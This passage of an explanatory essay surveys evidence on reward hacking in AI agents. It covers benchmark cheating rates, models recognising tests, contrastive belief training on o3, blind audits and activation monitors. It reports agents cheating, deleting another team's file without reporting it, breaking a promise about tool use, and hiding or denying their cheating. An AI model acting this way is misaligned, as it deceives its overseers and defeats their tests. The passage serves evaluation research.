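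If n trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses would require 30 million trials without a failure. A single failure in 10,000 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

Test runs are seldom fully independent. If the developers ran 100 tasks 100 times each, and cheating depended mostly on the task, they would have closer to 100 independent trials than 10,000, and the upper bound on the cheating rate would be about 3%.

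The bound also holds only if the system is used in conditions like those of the test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most agents still copied a cheat that was marked as rejected.

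The cheating also carried over to new problems. On a different problem, with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. If a developer tested agents one at a time and then deployed them as a team, the bound from those tests would not apply to the deployment.

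### Current cheating rates

Current models sometimes cheat on their tasks. The newest broad measurements come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for harmful behaviour. For each of 20 models, its reward-hacking benchmark gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

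Four of the rates below come from the tracker's newest model reports. The other four come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same benchmark.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
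| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% may well be. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so both figures probably come from only a few cheating runs. The number of scenarios also matters, because a model that never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from all situations of that kind could still cheat in up to 11% of those situations.

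Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on how carefully someone looks for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit in which 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks were reviewed individually. When models were not warned against cheating, 37.1% of successful attempts involved it. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3% of logs or 3.4% of successful attempts. In June, METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating attempts.

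Asking the model can't replace an audit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably say so when asked. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, they called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. This figure isn't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks were different and involved hacking into simulated systems.

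### When a model recognises the test

Rates of misaligned actions seem to be falling in the newest models from some companies. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and possibly destructive actions in realistic workplace tests. Such a fall could mean that the model cares more about what its users want, or that it has become better at working out what the grader is looking for.

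A small experiment suggests that the second explanation is worth taking seriously. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without one extra line in the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

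peralice calls the comparison very tentative because it covers one environment and the work took a couple of days. An honest model might also take the line as a hint that shortcuts are unwelcome here, much as Hoang's chess prompt specified for Astra what counted as its own ability. That wouldn't explain why the line had so little effect on Fable 5.1, though Fable 5.1 may have been worse at taking hints. On a separate programming task with known loopholes, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway. peralice at first assumed that the grader had wrongly marked some of the runs as cheating, because the model's account of its work sounded honest, but the numbers it claimed to have used were not the ones in its code.

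Clean test results are also weaker evidence of honesty if an agent may be able to recognise tests. Suppose a developer thinks an agent is equally likely to be honest or to be a cheat that misbehaves in 20% of tasks but never when it recognises a test. If the cheat recognised none of the tests, 14 clean results would make the agent more than 20 times as likely to be honest as to be a cheat. If it recognised 95% of them, the developer would need about 300 clean results to reach the same confidence, and if it recognised all of them, no number of clean results would be enough.

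OpenAI's researchers use the term "metagaming" for a broader habit of reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, whether or not the model has concluded that it is being tested. For instance, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. During a part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training, the share of attempts at alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on tests of ability. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because it also occurred in a task where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

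Metagaming doesn't always improve behaviour. In several of OpenAI's tests, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high while metagaming increased. A model can also guess wrongly about what a test measures. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was completely mistaken in about 70% of samples from one of Apollo Research's tests.

A drop in both metagaming and misbehaviour is hard to interpret. In a test where the model must either report failing numbers honestly or falsify a log, o3's rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of this training and release, and its rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or to stop writing down its metagaming.

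Developers have a few ways to check whether recognition explains a good result:

- **Change what the model knows about the test.** This is what peralice did. If behaviour moves a lot when the only new information is that somebody is measuring it, the original score is a poor guide to ordinary use.
- **Change what the model stands to lose.** In one of OpenAI's tests, a high score would block the model's release. In a second version, a low score would. Talk about being evaluated increased during training only in the version that gave the model a reason to underperform.
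- **Suppress the recognition directly.** In 2025, Hua and colleagues taught a model to add a certain kind of note to its code only when it believed that it was under test. By adding a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity, they got it to behave on tests as it did in use. They had planted the habit themselves, so it may have been easier to suppress than one that a model picks up by itself.
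- **Look at real use.** OpenAI found and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of its own staff's coding conversations and about 0.03% of replies in a sample from ChatGPT. Those figures count only what the models wrote down.

### Test cases where the proxy and the intention diverge

Developers can also build a task in which an agent whose objective is working software would act differently from one whose objective is passing tests. They might tell the coding agent that a $40 item should cost $27 after discounts, and include a faulty test that passes only if the price is $28. An agent that aims for working software would write code that charges $27 and report the conflict, while one that aims to pass tests would write code that charges $28.

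One result from a task where two agents would behave differently can be stronger evidence of which objective was learned than thousands of ordinary passes. Suppose an agent with the intended objective would charge $27 in 95% of attempts, and an agent with the wrong objective would do so in 5%. Seeing $27 once multiplies the odds in favour of the intended objective by 19. Ten thousand passes on tasks where the agents behave identically would not change the odds.

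*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a late training version of an OpenAI model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Tests like this have two weaknesses. First, somebody has to think of the wrong aim beforehand, as with the red doors in the maze. A case that separates "working software" from "passing tests" won't reveal an agent that aims at short code. Second, a capable model may recognise that the conflict is artificial. In similar tests, one model chose what users wanted because, it reasoned, graders would reward that choice. GPT-5.5 also took the contrast between grader and user to be a test and followed the user. Siding with the grader is therefore decent evidence of reward-seeking, but siding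 with the user is weak evidence against it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a method that avoids putting the conflict in the prompt. A reward-seeking model decides what to do based on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so changing those beliefs should change its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed the beliefs through further training and measured how much the behaviour changed.

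The researchers instilled each belief with thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and minutes of meetings, written as though a claim were true. The claims were about matters of taste in code, where no choice is correct. For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. One set of documents described an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to comprehensions. The documents never showed an AI adapting its code to the grader, because the model could then have copied that behaviour without aiming for a higher score.

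A single belief was not enough to show which objective a model had learned. If a model learns that graders reward comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have concluded that users probably like comprehensions too. In early trials, one model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must agree with the law, and started writing them.

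The researchers therefore set two parties against each other and trained two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other copy's documents, it is the other way round. Each copy saw about 20 million tokens, split evenly between the two parties. If R is how often a copy writes comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants them, users don't}) - R(\text{users want them, grader doesn't})$$

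If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero.

Højmark and colleagues compare different features by converting each rate R to its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). A feature that is already present 98% of the time can rise by only two percentage points, so the ordinary scale would hide a strong preference. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%.

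### What the method found in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. They used three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law as a control. Covering every pairing in both directions required 36 retrained models for each saved version.

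Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever party opposed the grader, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later models had simply been better at learning from documents, all the gaps should have grown. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main tests.

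The promise task also tested whether the model keeps its word, which is more serious than style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs to finish the job. New documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
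|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In a second task, where the model could falsify a report, the gap was also small for the early version and large for the late version.

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, which would make sense if the model had assumed this all along. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped it from breaking the promise, even though in that version the leadership wanted the task finished. The model did behave more honestly, but it would probably stop doing so if it came to believe that graders no longer cared about honesty.

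In one run the researchers picked out, the late version recalled from the documents that the leadership counts a broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that a grader would run only the unit tests, promised never to use the tool, and then used it.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two open models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to reward-hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to do that. Redwood had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster and more openly, which fits the difference between the two models.

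### Checking the method on models with known aims

A measurement that always pointed to the grader would have produced many of these results. To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. The version trained to please the grader, for instance, had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users.

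On the other three tests, the method still worked for the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but it placed the model trained to please users slightly on the grader's side. The researchers think this model had learned its objective less thoroughly and that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. Both explanations are plausible, and compared with the original model, the gap had moved in the users' favour. But someone who measured this model without knowing its history would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whom it was trained to please. The method is more trustworthy for comparing versions of one model than for identifying a single model's objective, and the o3 result is such a comparison.

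A gap near zero is hard to interpret because it could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't learn or recall the new belief. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and models often failed to recall the new beliefs during more complicated tasks. Training on 20 million tokens might also change a model in unintended ways, and a more capable model might notice that the belief was planted.

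The evidence is also limited in range. The rise over training was measured in one training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and the versions tested are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also does not distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval as an end from one that pursues it as a means, perhaps to avoid being changed. An agent that doesn't seek reward could still pursue something its user doesn't want, such as short code. Still, the 78-point gap is the most direct evidence so far that ordinary training for ability can produce something like Christiano's instrumental policy.

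### Blind audits of planted objectives

Developers can also ask investigators to look for wrong aims without telling them what to expect. If the investigators find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how well they can detect such aims, so researchers have tested this ability on models with deliberately planted aims.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They taught it about the errors using invented documents, a method Højmark and colleagues later used to change beliefs about graders. The model went on to exploit some errors that it had read about but never practised, so it had learned a general aim and not just a list of tricks. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three discovered the aim by examining the training data and the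 model's internal activity and by questioning the model. The fourth team, which could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. If the rate were 75%, and a developer initially put the chance that a model had a hidden aim at 20%, an audit that found nothing would lower that estimate to about 6%. This is a useful reduction, but it assumes that real hidden aims are as easy to find as planted ones. An aim that arises by accident may leave no revealing documents in the training data. The team without inside access failed, which also suggests that a customer like the shop owner, who can only prompt the agent, would struggle to audit it.

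Audits are better at showing that a failure can happen than at showing how often it does. Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies in its own audits, because it deliberately searched for interesting failures and often tailored scenarios to particular models. Another model may show a lower failure rate only because nobody has found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

### Evidence from internal activations

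A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals its aim directly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the reasoning. In tests for reward-seeking, versions of o3 acted to please the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but reasoned openly about graders in only 30–32%. OpenAI concluded from its work on GPT-6 Astra that audits need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

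The network's internal activity is another source of evidence. Højmark and colleagues review Anthropic's reports on its own models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers could predict from internal activity how easy an environment was to exploit, and the difference became clearer as training went on.

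A classifier like this shows only that information is present. An honest model could notice that a test is weak and still fix the bug properly, as a careful programmer might. Intervening gives stronger evidence. When researchers pushed Fable 5's activity away from the pattern associated with graders, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the pattern was affecting what the model did. However, Højmark and colleagues point out that these experiments detect awareness of graders, not whether the model puts the grader's wishes ahead of the user's when they conflict.

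These readings also need checking against known cases. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of innocent episodes and catches half of the real cases, a flagged share of 5% means that about 6% of episodes are real cases and 38% of the flags are false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of innocent episodes, the same flagged share could occur with no real cases. Models with planted aims are also useful here, because researchers know which episodes the monitor should flag.

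### Estimating behaviour without sampling

None of this helps much with extremely rare failures. If a coding agent deletes a shop's records once in 100 million tasks, no affordable test will detect this. The Alignment Research Center, which devised the vault and diamond example, is trying to estimate how often a network behaves in a particular way by analysing its weights, without running it on sample inputs.

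A single artificial neuron shows how this could work. Many networks use a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose its input follows a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One could estimate the unit's average output by drawing 10,000 inputs, with a typical error of about 0.006. But calculus gives the answer directly:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, Z)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

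A similar calculation gives the output's variance, about 0.341. These numbers describe the input to the next layer, where we repeat the same kind of calculation.

In a whole network, the values in each layer also depend on one another, and their distribution becomes less like a bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks these changes with quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants describe how values vary together, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to a maximum order K. In a network with n neurons per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as n grows, so the method suits wide networks.

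Their May 2026 paper proves that the method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach high accuracy in sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth. The theorem covers simple networks with random weights and smooth polynomial units. In experiments with the usual kind of unit and 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling at the highest order tested.

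The advantage is greatest for rare events. If an event has a small probability p, the typical error of an estimate from N samples is √(p/N). Simply guessing that the probability is zero gives an error of p. Sampling is therefore worse than guessing zero whenever

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{N}} > p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{1}{N}$$

Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples. For events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, or roughly one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% of the true probability. Sampling would have had a typical error of about 1,000%.

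A method like this could eventually be used in training as well as testing. Ordinary training may never sample a disastrous action, so the system may never learn to avoid it, but the training score could include a calculated estimate of that action's probability from the start.

So far, this work applies only to untrained networks. The method relies on statistical regularities in random weights, and training replaces some of these with structure. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees weaken as soon as the weights stop being random. They expect that handling trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights.

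The method also needs exact mathematical definitions of the inputs and the failure. "The refund equals the amount paid" could be written as a formula, but nobody has a formula for the tasks that shop owners will type in, or for what counts as working software. Even a perfect version of the method would only give the probability of the failure as defined, and that definition would be another proxy for the intended objective.

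### Which evidence rules out which failure

| Evidence | What a good result can rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in n independent tests | A failure rate above about 3/n in use that resembles the tests | Rarer failures, failures in other kinds of use, and good behaviour that depends on recognising a test |
| Similar behaviour whether or not the model thinks it is in a test | Test recognition as the main reason for a good score on those tasks | A wrong aim that earns good scores in both cases |
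| Right choices where proxy and intention diverge | Pursuit of that particular proxy, if the model didn't recognise the test | Pursuit of a proxy nobody thought of |
| No gap towards the grader after contrastive belief updates | Strong reward-seeking on those tasks, if the new beliefs took hold | Wrong aims that have nothing to do with the grader |
| Nothing found by auditors who have found planted aims | Hidden aims about as easy to find as the planted ones | Aims that are harder to find, and how often a known failure occurs |
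| No effect when researchers alter the network's representation of graders | Dependence on that representation in the cases tested | Dependence on information stored in another form |
| A low failure probability calculated from the weights | Rare failures that sampling would miss, so far only in wide random networks | Anything in a trained model, and any failure without an exact definition |
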